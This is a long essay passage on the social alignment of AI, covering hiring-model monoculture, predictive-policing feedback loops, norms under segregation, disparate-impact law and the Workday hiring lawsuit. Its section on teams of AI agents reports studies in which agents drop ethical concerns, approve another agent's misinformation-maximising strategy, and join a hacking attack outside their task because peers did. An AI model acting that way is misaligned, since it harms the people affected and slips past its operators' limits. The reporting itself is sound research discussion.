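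Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the most obvious harm of employers sharing a hiring model, that more people end up jobless, may not exist. If ten employers have one job each, ten people get jobs, however many models the employers use. In a small example, two firms take turns to hire one person each from three candidates. A given candidate has a one in three chance of ending up jobless whether the firms share a ranking (2 of the 6 possible rankings) or use separate ones (12 of the 36 possible combinations).

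They also doubt that a shared model is more likely to shut out a whole racial group. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture of algorithms might not. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, while a mixture still could through an unlucky combination of rankings. A shared model might also make discrimination easier to find, since there is only one ranking to examine.

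Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers depends on a fixed number of places, which is more plausible for jobs than for loans. A lender can approve everyone who clears its cut-off. If ten lenders share a model that underrates someone, she gets no loan, and nobody else gets one in her place. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms let more people through when each firm takes everyone above a fixed score, but they don't think hiring works that way.

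When firms all use the same ranking of job applicants, the order in which they hire doesn't affect who is left without a job, so the same people may miss out year after year. A change in that order can change who misses out if each firm has its own ranking.

### How a better algorithm can make hiring worse

Employers can also lose from sharing a model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is available to both and more accurate than either recruiter. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions on ranking errors, there is always some such algorithm that each firm would prefer whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people overall if both kept their recruiters.

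An invented example shows how this can happen. Two good applicants and one weak one apply. A recruiter ranks the weak applicant first 20%, second 40% and last 40% of the time. The algorithm never ranks the weak applicant first, but ranks them second 56% and last 44% of the time, so it ranks applicants better than a recruiter does. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the weak applicant, averaged over picking first and picking second.

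| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 26% | 30% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 28% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms adopt it, each has a 28% chance of hiring the weak applicant, up from 26% when both used recruiters. Two firms with the same ranking hire its top two applicants, so the weak applicant gets a job whenever the algorithm doesn't rank them last. A second recruiter would have judged the remaining applicants independently and caught some of the first recruiter's mistakes.

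The loss in this example is small, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm would remove it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible welfare loss in a related model of hiring and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk overall.

### How predictive policing feeds on its own data

Alignment can also fail to compose over time, when one system makes many decisions that each seem reasonable. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyse software that uses crime records to decide where to send police. In their simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods. A visit to A has a 10% chance of uncovering a crime, and a visit to B has an 11% chance. Each day goes as follows:

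1. The software sends the officer to A or B at random, with probabilities in proportion to the number of past incidents on record in each.
2. If the officer finds a crime, the record for that neighbourhood grows by one. The other record stays the same, because no officer was there to add to it.
3. The software uses the new records to choose the next day's destination.

Suppose the two records start out equal. The officer visits each neighbourhood half the time, and B supplies 0.11/(0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%, of the new incidents. B's share of the record therefore tends to rise above half, which sends the officer there more often. In general, if B's share of the record is s, its expected share of new incidents is

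0.11s / [0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)],

which is greater than s whenever both neighbourhoods have some incidents on record. Even when B already has 90% of the record, it supplies 90.8% of new incidents. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B, for a difference in crime of one percentage point. If the two crime rates are equal, the software doesn't learn that either. The officer's time settles into a random split that depends on the records at the start.

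The researchers also ran simulations with police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California. In one, they paired the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on the underlying rates, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of the police visits, but it ended up with all of them. Including reports from residents, which in the model don't depend on where officers go, weakened the feedback loop but didn't remove it.

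Their remedy is to discard some of the incidents that police discover. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the incidents they discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. In the simulations, this made patrols match the crime rates. But it assumes that officers and residents record crime at the true rate everywhere, and the researchers acknowledge considerable evidence that they don't.

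Whether the loop is technical or social misalignment depends on what the police department wants. Ensign and colleagues assume that it wants patrols in proportion to crime, and the software doesn't provide that. A department that only wants to find as many incidents as possible would be satisfied, because sending the officer to B every day uncovers about 110 incidents in 1,000 days, compared with about 105 if visits are in proportion to crime. B's residents would then receive all of the patrols, and A's residents would receive none.

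### Teams of AI agents

Companies increasingly assign tasks to teams of AI agents, which are language models that have set roles and pass work to one another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves as well in a team as it does alone, using 12 tasks in which business goals conflicted with ethics.

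Ten of the tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, with scenarios based on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. In one, a regional bank wants to expand and raise its profit margins, goals that Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The teams had managers, specialists and interns that emailed each other. A separate model graded each proposal on its business value and on how well it followed the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

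On a scale from 0 to 1, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.55 higher than a single agent on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Single agents refused more tasks, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but about 78% of the ethics gap remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. They gave the teams an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents 0.72.

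The other two tasks involved writing software. In one, a hospital had to decide which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Teams found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases.

The transcripts suggest two reasons for the difference. Managers split the work into narrow parts, so an agent assigned to prepare financial projections did so without considering who might get hurt. Agents also failed to correct each other. When some agents raised ethical concerns by email, others ignored those agents and then left them off later messages. In a task to recommend news articles, one agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent to approve it. The second agent approved it, although its own algorithm was more balanced.

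The results vary by model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the proposals and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap. The experiment is evidence that a team can behave worse than its members do alone, but it is weaker evidence of how today's teams behave, because all of these models are now out of date.

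It is also weaker evidence for the composition claim than it first seems. Großmann cites it along with several similar studies, but concedes that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. An agent that designs a strategy to spread misinformation is itself breaking Anthropic's principles, whatever the other agents do. In another of the studies, by De Marzo and colleagues, an agent counts as aligned if it sticks to its own default opinion. Pressure to conform can move a whole population to the opposite view, but by then the individual agents have given up their defaults too, so they are no longer aligned by that definition.

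Großmann's most vivid example has the same limitation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. One agent noted that the attack was outside its task, then carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". The group influenced the agent, but an aligned agent would have stopped anyway.

### More submissions than an institution can read

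Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that every AI system is aligned. They point out that public bodies have long relied on the effort of writing a comment, filing an appeal or requesting a record to keep submissions to a number that staff can read. After the 2020 US election, activists without advanced tools flooded local election offices with requests for records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI makes this kind of flooding far easier.

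Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the result as a congestion game, in which people compete for a limited resource, here officials' attention. Suppose an agency's staff can read 100 comments a month and choose at random when more arrive. If 100 residents send one each, staff read them all. If one resident uses a chatbot to write 100 different comments, staff read about 50 of hers and about half of her neighbours'. Her neighbours then have a reason to do the same. Once everyone sends 100, staff read 100 of the 10,000 comments, and about 36% of residents have none of theirs read.

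Each chatbot in this story helped someone write to her government, which is lawful and something most people would encourage. The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but any bias in the sorting would affect whose views officials see.

The argument rests on examples and reasoning, not on a measurement of how much AI has slowed agencies down. The effort that submissions used to take also kept out some people officials should have heard from, such as those who had little time or wrote poorly. An agency that required that effort again to stop the flood of submissions would again exclude them.

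### Another meaning of social alignment

In the philosophy of work, "social alignment" can also refer to technology's effect on how people cooperate. On this view, tools, rules and customs together make some kinds of cooperation easier than others. Drivers at a junction, for example, rely on turn signals, the layout of the road and traffic law. Someone with an office can leave the door open to show that visitors are welcome, which nobody can do in an open-plan room.

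Financial trading shows how automation can change cooperation without preventing anyone from meeting their goals. Traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange once stood together in a pit, where reputation and returning favours mattered. Today they can trade from anywhere without knowing who the other party is, and the other party is often an algorithm. Each trader may get the trade she wants, and more people can take part, but they have less reason to form lasting relationships.

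The workplace matters especially because many people learn there to get along with strangers whose backgrounds and opinions differ from theirs. If employees take their questions to an AI assistant instead of each other, they may get more done but have less practice at this. AI may also change norms. For example, people who get used to giving orders to assistants with female names and voices might come to expect more deference from women. These conjectures still need testing.

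Korinek and Balwit compare a system's choices with what people already agree on, while this meaning concerns how AI changes the relationships and norms that such agreement depends on. An assistant could respect all existing norms and still gradually weaken the habits that maintain them.

### Misalignment or a collective-action problem

A critic could accept that all of these harms are real but deny that most of them involve a misaligned AI system. The two firms and the 100 residents face ordinary collective-action problems, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off. Overfishing and traffic jams arose in the same way long before AI, and people did not blame them on defects in the boats or cars.

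The critic is right about the residents. If one person sends a single comment while everyone else sends 100, she achieves almost nothing, and people may not agree that she ought to hold back. By Korinek and Balwit's formal criterion, her chatbot does not contradict any shared ranking of her options.

By contrast, any one of the ten employers could reduce the harm alone. If one switched to an independent model that also rejected half of all applicants, about 256 of the 512 people whom all ten had rejected would get an interview. Suppose that model is just as accurate and costs no more. If people broadly agree that an employer should then avoid repeating everyone else's rejections, an employer that keeps the shared model violates that norm. Its system is socially misaligned by itself, and the harm no longer comes only from the combination of systems.

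When no operator can improve matters alone, the arrangement as a whole can contradict what people agree on. Residents might all prefer a limit of one comment each to a flood of 10,000, even though none of them would gain by stopping first. We can reasonably call such an arrangement socially misaligned, even though an audit of each chatbot would find nothing to fix. Any remedy therefore has to apply to all of the users or to the agency.

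The critic's comparison with fishing and traffic also understates what AI contributes. The incentives are old, but AI removes some of the disagreement and effort that used to limit the damage. Ten recruiters who read the same résumé will often disagree, while ten copies of a model with the same instructions will usually give much the same answer. Residents always had a reason to send more than one comment, but few had the time to write 100 without AI.

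## Whose norms count, and what follows when a society's norms are unjust

People can agree on an unjust arrangement. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insured mortgages, told its staff in a 1938 manual that a stable neighbourhood had to keep "the same social and racial classes". A lending program that followed the manual would have done what the government, most lenders and many White buyers expected. The program therefore seems to be socially aligned, if social alignment means fitting society's norms.

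### The norms people hold

The norms people hold may differ from justified norms, which people have good reason to hold. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) explains what it takes for people to hold a norm, and Dönmez and Falenska consider her account especially relevant to specifying how AI should behave. In her account, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members prefer to follow it on two conditions. The first is that they expect most others to follow it (an empirical expectation). The second is that they expect most others to think they should follow it, perhaps strongly enough to punish them if they don't (a normative expectation).

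Suppose a loan officer in a segregated town turns down a Black applicant with a good income. He has seen his colleagues do the same, and he believes they would shun him if he didn't. Refusing such applicants is therefore a norm at his bank, whatever he privately thinks of it.

A norm depends on what people believe about each other, so it can outlast their support for it. The sociologist Hubert O'Gorman found that in 1968 most White American adults greatly overestimated how many other White people supported racial segregation. A developer who studied the loan officer's decisions would conclude that he favours segregation, even though he might say in confidence that he dislikes it.

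Neither developer would learn whether the norm is justified. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that we can't work out what an AI system ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because they may be mistaken. Much alignment research relies on this kind of evidence. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a substitute. If people in the segregated town rated a model's answers, a reward model trained on those ratings could learn to give high scores to refusals of Black applicants.

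### A lender in a segregated country

Suppose the law of a country bars Black families from buying homes in White districts, and a lender's system refuses every Black applicant who wants a mortgage there. We can then argue:

1. A system is socially aligned if its choices fit the prevailing norms of its society.
2. The prevailing norms of this country require lenders to refuse these applicants.
3. The system refuses them.
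4. Therefore, the system is socially aligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and in the example the system refuses the applicants by stipulation. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny either that prevailing norms set the standard or that these norms are the prevailing ones.

If the law settles which norms prevail, the country's norms clearly require refusal. Korinek and Balwit's formal criterion instead requires near-universal agreement among members of society, including Black residents. If they make up a fifth of the population and oppose segregation, society has no agreed ranking of "refuse" and "approve". The system then violates no agreed norm, so it isn't misaligned, but neither is a rival system that ignores race. A criterion that allows legal segregation is not much better than one that favors it.

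The criterion does worse when the excluded group is small. If Black residents are 2% of the population and near-universal agreement means 95%, the other 98% can meet the threshold without them. Excluded people may also stop objecting. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation and want less. A society whose victims had given up hope could therefore look better aligned under this criterion than one whose victims protested.

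Under Korinek and Balwit's broader, welfare-based definition, the harm to the refused families would at least count, but the gains to enough prejudiced neighbours could outweigh it, as in the landlord example.

How we should respond depends partly on what we think morality is. Cultural relativists hold that whatever a society's norms allow is right in that society, so for them the system did nothing wrong. Moral realists hold that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes, so a whole society can be mistaken.

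### Accepting the conclusion

We could accept that the system was socially aligned but deny that social alignment is always good. We already treat legality this way when we call a law valid but wicked. An auditor could then use statutes, surveys and people's behaviour to establish whether a system is socially aligned, without settling any moral question.

If social alignment means following a society's norms even when they are unjust, calling a system "socially aligned" doesn't recommend it. In a country whose norms kept Black families out of White districts, a bank that secretly lent to Black families in those districts would be socially misaligned, and its misalignment would be admirable. A regulator who required social alignment there would be requiring discrimination. We would need some other standard to judge when social alignment is worth having.

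Realists can accept this response easily, because they already think a society's norms may be wrong. Cultural relativists can't accept it, because they recognise no standard other than the society's norms by which the country's segregation could be bad. They could condemn segregation by their own society's norms, but they would have to admit that the segregationists' condemnation of them is just as sound.

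Gabriel rejects the view that whoever governs a territory gains the right to decide how people use AI there, which he calls a naive form of cultural relativism. He thinks developers may have to build in limits against oppressive practices, even widely supported ones.

### Norms that would survive reflection

Another response is to count only the norms that people would endorse after reflection. Support for segregation rested partly on false beliefs about Black people and, by 1968, on a false belief about what other White people wanted. Someone who thought carefully and knew the facts would no longer have those reasons to support it.

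When Gabriel discusses informed preferences, he cites David Hume's view that someone can have full information, reason soundly about means, and still have any goal, including harming others. A White homeowner could know everything relevant and still want only White neighbours. If we required her to give Black families' interests the same weight as her own while she reflects, she would probably reject segregation, but only because we had assumed the equality that segregationists deny.

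Philosophers such as Immanuel Kant and Derek Parfit thought that reason itself rules out some goals. If they were right, we wouldn't have to assume equality separately. But Gabriel points out that people who share this view agree little about which goals reason requires.

In practice, nobody can observe what people would endorse under ideal conditions, so an operator could attribute its own opinions to the public and say that anyone who disagreed hadn't thought hard enough.

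This response is a compromise between relativism and realism. Norms still depend on people's attitudes, but on improved versions of them. If careful reflection led two societies to opposite norms, the result would still be relativism, though a more demanding kind.

### Human rights

We could also refuse to count any norm that violates human rights. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights grants its rights to everyone regardless of race, which rules out the segregated lender. Gabriel finds this approach attractive because people can support human rights for different reasons. Some think human life is sacred, while others think rights are a proven way to limit harm. Human rights also have justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. John Rawls called this kind of agreement an "overlapping consensus".

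The consensus on human rights was weakest where we most need it, in societies with unjust norms. No state voted against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights when the United Nations adopted it in 1948, but eight abstained, including South Africa, whose new government was beginning to build apartheid. A South African official could have asked why an agreement among other countries should bind his own.

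Global agreement also changes over time. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Japan proposed that the covenant of the League of Nations endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals. The proposal won 11 of 17 votes but failed because Woodrow Wilson, the chair, insisted on unanimity. There was no global consensus against racial discrimination that year. If we say that people had a right to equal treatment anyway, then that right doesn't come from agreement, and we have moved towards moral realism.

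Human rights also leave many questions open. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, have wide support but give little guidance about what a system should aim for. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have much less support in practice. The doctrine is also mainly about how states treat individuals, so it isn't clear what it requires of a private company's software. The segregated lender clearly violates human rights, but the doctrine would not have settled whether Earnest should use college default rates.

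### Principles that people could justify to each other

In the journal article *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Keeling argue that an AI system should follow principles that come from a fair process. They say that popular targets, such as following human intentions, ignore the need to justify a system to the people it affects, who may have very different beliefs about value.

The segregated country's norms fail this test. Black residents had no equal say in its laws, and it is hard to justify excluding them without assuming their interests matter less. The number of White residents who support the law and the size of the excluded group don't matter, because the lender has to justify its system to the people it refuses. The account is therefore incompatible with the premise that prevailing norms set the standard.

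One way to make a process fair is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who doesn't know whether she is Black or White would take a serious risk by choosing segregated lending. In the experiments in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, participants who didn't know their own position more often chose a principle that told an AI assistant to prioritise the worst-off. The experiments used principles because the public can understand and debate them more easily than a large dataset of individual choices.

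*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) draws on Jürgen Habermas's distinction between justifying a norm by reasoning alone and justifying it to the people it affects, who can argue back. Levine and colleagues have proposed a compromise in which developers model affected people's objections in advance. But *Measuring AI Accountability* cites evidence that language models still don't simulate people well enough to represent them on contested ethical questions. A model that had learned mostly from White residents' writing would represent the Black families particularly poorly.

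*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes a similar process based on social roles, arguing that a system should follow standards appropriate to its role and that all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. A lending system's role, for example, might be to judge who can repay. The stakeholders' agreement is essential because a role can itself be unjust. In the segregated country, a loan officer's role included keeping White districts White.

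The fair-process account has to start from some moral assumptions, so it can't be neutral between all moral views. Gabriel describes the political theories it draws on as starting from the conviction that people are free and equal, which a committed segregationist denies. This lack of neutrality seems acceptable, because a standard that was neutral on this point couldn't rule out segregation.

The account deliberately requires much less than a complete moral theory. Gabriel thinks that even if we discovered the true theory, we couldn't convince everyone of it by evidence and argument alone, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Moral realists can accept the account for that reason, and so can many people who doubt that moral facts exist. Cultural relativists can't accept it in full, because it overrides the norms of any society that treats some of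 its members as inferior. Within that limit it allows variation, and Gabriel and colleagues accept that the right principles may depend partly on local customs.

Current alignment methods fall far short of this standard. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine crowdsourcing, training on human feedback, and training on a written constitution. They argue that where people reasonably disagree, none of these methods gives us enough reason to think a system's answers are correct or makes those answers politically legitimate.

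### Measuring disagreement

Korinek and Balwit's criterion gives no guidance where people disagree, but a society split 90 to 10 disagrees less than one split evenly. In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure the difference. They define misalignment on an issue as the probability that two randomly chosen agents, whether people or AI systems, have incompatible goals.

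Suppose n agents fall into two opposed groups of sizes a and b. The score is

2ab / [n(n − 1)].

The score is 0.10 if 100 people split 95 to 5, and 0.51 if they split 50 to 50. It can go higher with more than two opposed groups. For k equal groups in a large population, it is close to (k − 1)/k.

Now take ten residents of the segregated country, nine of whom want lenders to refuse Black applicants in White districts. We can calculate the score before and after adding a lending system to the population:

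| Population | For refusal | Against refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents only | 9 | 1 | 0.20 |
| With a system that refuses Black applicants | 10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| With a system that ignores race | 9 | 2 | 0.33 |

The discriminatory system reduces measured misalignment and the fair one increases it, because the formula measures how much agents conflict, not which of them is right. A developer who tried to minimise the score would therefore always side with the majority.

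The full model also allows two goals to conflict partially, with a value c between 0 and 1, and gives each agent a weight w for how much it cares about the issue. Each pair of agents contributes c√(w₁w₂). If a refused applicant cares as much as possible (w = 1) and the lender barely cares (w = 0.01), their complete conflict (c = 1) contributes only 0.1. If the lender is indifferent (w = 0), the conflict contributes nothing, even though the applicant loses the same loan as they would with a hostile lender.

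Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out power relations between agents, and it treats every agent as equally likely to be picked. The model is more useful for finding where a conflict lies. In their example of a shop's recommender system, the misalignment score among the customer, the shop and the system is 0.09 for groceries and 0.42 for household goods, where the system pushes impulse purchases. A single score for the whole relationship would not show this difference.

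### The dispute over disparate impact

Americans disagree about whether the law should forbid neutral rules that disadvantage a racial group. On April 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give such cases low priority. That September, the EEOC began closing its remaining disparate-impact complaints, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact by organisations that receive federal money. The new credit regulations, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the Federal Trade Commission's change of policy followed in 2026.

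An executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue their employers under it. Some states have disparate-impact rules of their own. Even someone who thinks AI should simply follow the law would have to decide which part of American law to follow.

Supporters of the order argue that the law should protect individuals, who deserve to be judged on their own merits, and that groups can have different results even when no one has mistreated them. They share the Office of Legal Counsel's worry that liability for unequal results pushes companies towards quotas.

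Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that a neutral rule can prolong the effects of earlier exclusion, as Duke Power's diploma requirement did. They add that intent is hard to prove, especially when a company relies on a model that has no intentions, and that companies can still use the defence of business necessity. Supporters of the order answer that proving necessity in court is so expensive that cautious companies will aim for equal numbers instead.

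European Union law supports the defenders' position. A 2000 directive forbids indirect racial discrimination at work and in services available to the public. Once the person complaining has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to show that it didn't discriminate, for example by justifying its rule. The directive also lets member states adopt measures to compensate for disadvantages linked to race, so the American worry about race-conscious remedies has less force there.

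The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the directive in 2015 to an electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The company normally put its meters at 1.7 metres, but in a mostly Roma district it put them at six or seven metres, where customers couldn't read them. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. The Court accepted this as a legitimate aim but doubted that the company needed to treat the whole district this way, and left the final decision to a Bulgarian court. An American company that singled out a neighbourhood like this could still face a claim of intentional discrimination, but federal agencies would now be unlikely to pursue it without proof of intent.

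Suppose a lender uses the same scorecard in Boston and Berlin, and one of its inputs predicts default but disadvantages one racial group. Americans are divided about whether the lender should keep the input, so by Korinek and Balwit's criterion the scorecard isn't socially misaligned in Boston whether or not the lender keeps it. In Berlin the law requires the lender to justify the input, though a law doesn't prove that people broadly agree with it. Cultural relativists see no problem if the same input is acceptable in one city and wrong in the other. Realists suspect that one side is mistaken, although they can allow that different histories may justify different rules.

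The fair-process account treats this dispute very differently from segregation. A supporter of the order can tell a rejected Black applicant that the lender held everyone to the same standard and that adjusting it by race would wrong somebody else. If the lender drops the input and a White borrower then pays slightly more, a defender of disparate-impact law can tell her that the old rule kept out many people who would have repaid. Either listener may be unconvinced, but neither reason implies that the listener's interests count for less. When both sides can offer such reasons, a society can reasonably settle the question either way, as long as the political process is fair.

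People may not notice how deep a disagreement like this goes, because both sides say they want fairness. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including justice and fairness. He points out that people who endorse fairness may still disagree about whether it covers only how a system decides or also who gains and loses. The sample was also lopsided, since companies wrote many of the documents and Africa and South America had little representation.

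Both sides condemn refusing a loan because of the applicant's race. Someone can also oppose a legal penalty for a practice without thinking the practice is acceptable. A lender that knowingly chose the more discriminatory of two equally profitable models might therefore still break a norm after the repeal of the regulations.

### When norms change

White Americans' support for segregation fell during the twentieth century, so a system that had learned their norms in 1940 would have been out of date by 1970. AI may also affect how norms change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Lists of numbers represent each user's values, the assistant's picture of those values, and the "environment", which is the set of values that would serve the user best in current conditions. At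 each step:

- the user moves a fraction w of the way towards the environment, by learning from experience;
- the user also moves a fraction s of the way towards the average of her neighbours, and a fraction α towards the assistant's picture of her;
- the assistant moves its picture a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values.

The user's values also change slightly at random. The assistant's picture is based on her past, so it holds her back when conditions change. If the environment changes at a steady rate and we leave out neighbours and randomness, she ends up behind it by

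(α + λ) / (λw)

steps. With w = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, a user whose assistant has no influence on her (α = 0) is 20 steps behind. If α is 0.1, she is 40 steps behind, and if α is 0.5, she is 120 steps behind. A faster-learning assistant does less damage. With α at 0.1, raising λ to 0.5 cuts the delay from 40 steps to 24.

She may not notice the problem. The assistant's picture of her is always 1/λ steps out of date (10 steps when λ is 0.1), however much it influences her. It therefore seems to understand her equally well whether she is 20 steps behind the world or 120, and she has no reason to use it less. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

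In one version of the model, institutions adapt to what people currently value, so users who lag behind also slow change in the social environment they are trying to catch up with. If institutions respond at the same rate as users learn, the environment changes at half its independent pace when α is 0 and at a third of its independent pace when α equals λ.

The model also shows how a population can converge on norms that suit few of its members. Take two users who influence each other, one best served by a value of +1 and the other by −1, in conditions that don't change. They settle at

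±w / (w + 2s).

If s is very small, each settles close to the value that suits her. If s equals w, they settle at +0.33 and −0.33. If s is ten times w, they settle at about +0.05 and −0.05, which suits neither. In a larger population with very strong social influence, everyone ends up near the average of the values that suit them individually. If +1 suits nine people and −1 suits the tenth, they all approach 0.8, which is 0.2 away from what suits the nine and 1.8 away from what suits the tenth.

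This convergence comes from the users' influence on each other, not from the assistants. When conditions stay the same, each assistant's picture of its user comes to match her and stops pulling on her. But in an extension of the model, a developer gives every assistant the same fixed principles, which pull all users towards a common point even when they have little influence on each other.

The results come from equations and simulations, not from observing people who use assistants. The main model assumes that everyone has an assistant, that the same settings apply to everyone, and that values change linearly, which excludes people who react against pressure by becoming more extreme. It also leaves out births and deaths, although norms often change as one generation replaces another. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it represents the assistant's influence on its user,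 so an assistant that served the user's values faithfully without affecting them would cause no delay.

The model also assumes that values should move toward those of the environment. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong when a society is eroding human rights, and that attachment to older values could then protect people. The same equations describe assistants slowing reform in a country that is abandoning segregation and slowing decline in a country that is introducing it. One proposed remedy is to weaken an assistant's influence whenever its user's values diverge from those of her environment. In the country that is introducing segregation, this would weaken the assistant's influence just when it was helping her keep better values.

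## Whether norms should bind the operator, the AI system or the institution

A society that agrees on a norm still has to decide who must make AI systems follow it. Korinek and Balwit note that until recently, societies relied entirely on operators. Law and social pressure bind the operator, who has to make the system comply. Korinek and Balwit also describe an alternative in which society keeps those rules for operators and adds norms for the AI system itself.

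Binding the operator is enough if the operator complies fully with society's norms and the system is directly aligned with the operator, but either condition can fail.

The landlord who wants to reject Black tenants fails the first condition. The threat of a fine gives him a financial reason to comply only if

q × F > G,

where q is his chance of getting caught, F is the fine and G is what he gains by discriminating. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. To a lender with a 10% chance of getting caught, a penalty of that size is an expected cost of $250,000, so any discriminatory practice worth more than that would still pay.

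Ted, whose résumé screener discriminated even though he didn't want it to, meets the first condition but not the second. A fine can't make him more willing to comply, though it might make him test more carefully.

Korinek and Balwit think norms that bind the system can help in both cases. If software has to be unbiased, an unscrupulous company has less room to misbehave. The company may also be easier to catch, because an algorithm's decisions are easier to check for bias than those of individual loan officers. The same norms can guide someone like Ted toward good practice.

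Software can't pay a fine, so in practice society can bind a system by requiring it to have certain properties and penalising the company if it lacks them. Alternatively, a developer can train the system to refuse certain requests, whoever makes them, but the developer then still has Ted's problem of getting the system to follow the rule. Karvonen and Marks found large racial gaps in the outputs of models whose prompts included instructions not to discriminate.

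### Suing the vendor

Discrimination law mainly binds employers, but many employers buy their screening software from outside vendors. Derek Mobley sued one such vendor, the American company Workday, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time.

Workday was not the employer, so the court had to decide whether discrimination law applied to it. Before a hearing in May 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green, the court asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who had attended a historically Black college. An employer that bought the service without knowing this could deny any intent to discriminate, and the vendor could say it was not the employer.

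In July 2024, the court ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview (Law and the Workplace, 2024). The theory doesn't cover every vendor. In the court's example, an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants in a discriminatory way, and the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable because its product plays no part in determining whom to hire (National Law Review).

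Workday denies that its products recommend anyone or screen anyone out. One product compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California answered in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that software can participate in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically. The order allowed Mobley to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join the age claim.

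Workday also argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026 (HR Dive, 2026). *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reported another refusal to dismiss claims in June. Private lawsuits like this one matter more now that federal agencies have given up disparate-impact enforcement.

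More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to make them sue individually and to deny the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them.

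Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. People join such a lawsuit because employers keep rejecting them, so they would report rejections from both groups even if the features did make a difference. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants got interviews at each group of employers.

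Workday says the plaintiffs' expert has not analysed age because the data the parties exchanged doesn't include it. The company told HR Dive that its AI recruiting tools aren't trained to use or even identify characteristics such as race, age or disability. Leaving out these characteristics makes direct discrimination less likely but indirect discrimination harder to prove. LaCroix uses "non-verifiability" for situations in which a court or regulator can't confirm what happened, even if the people involved could see it.

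The court has not yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin will hear both of the November motions on March 9, 2027.

### Europe's duties for high-risk systems

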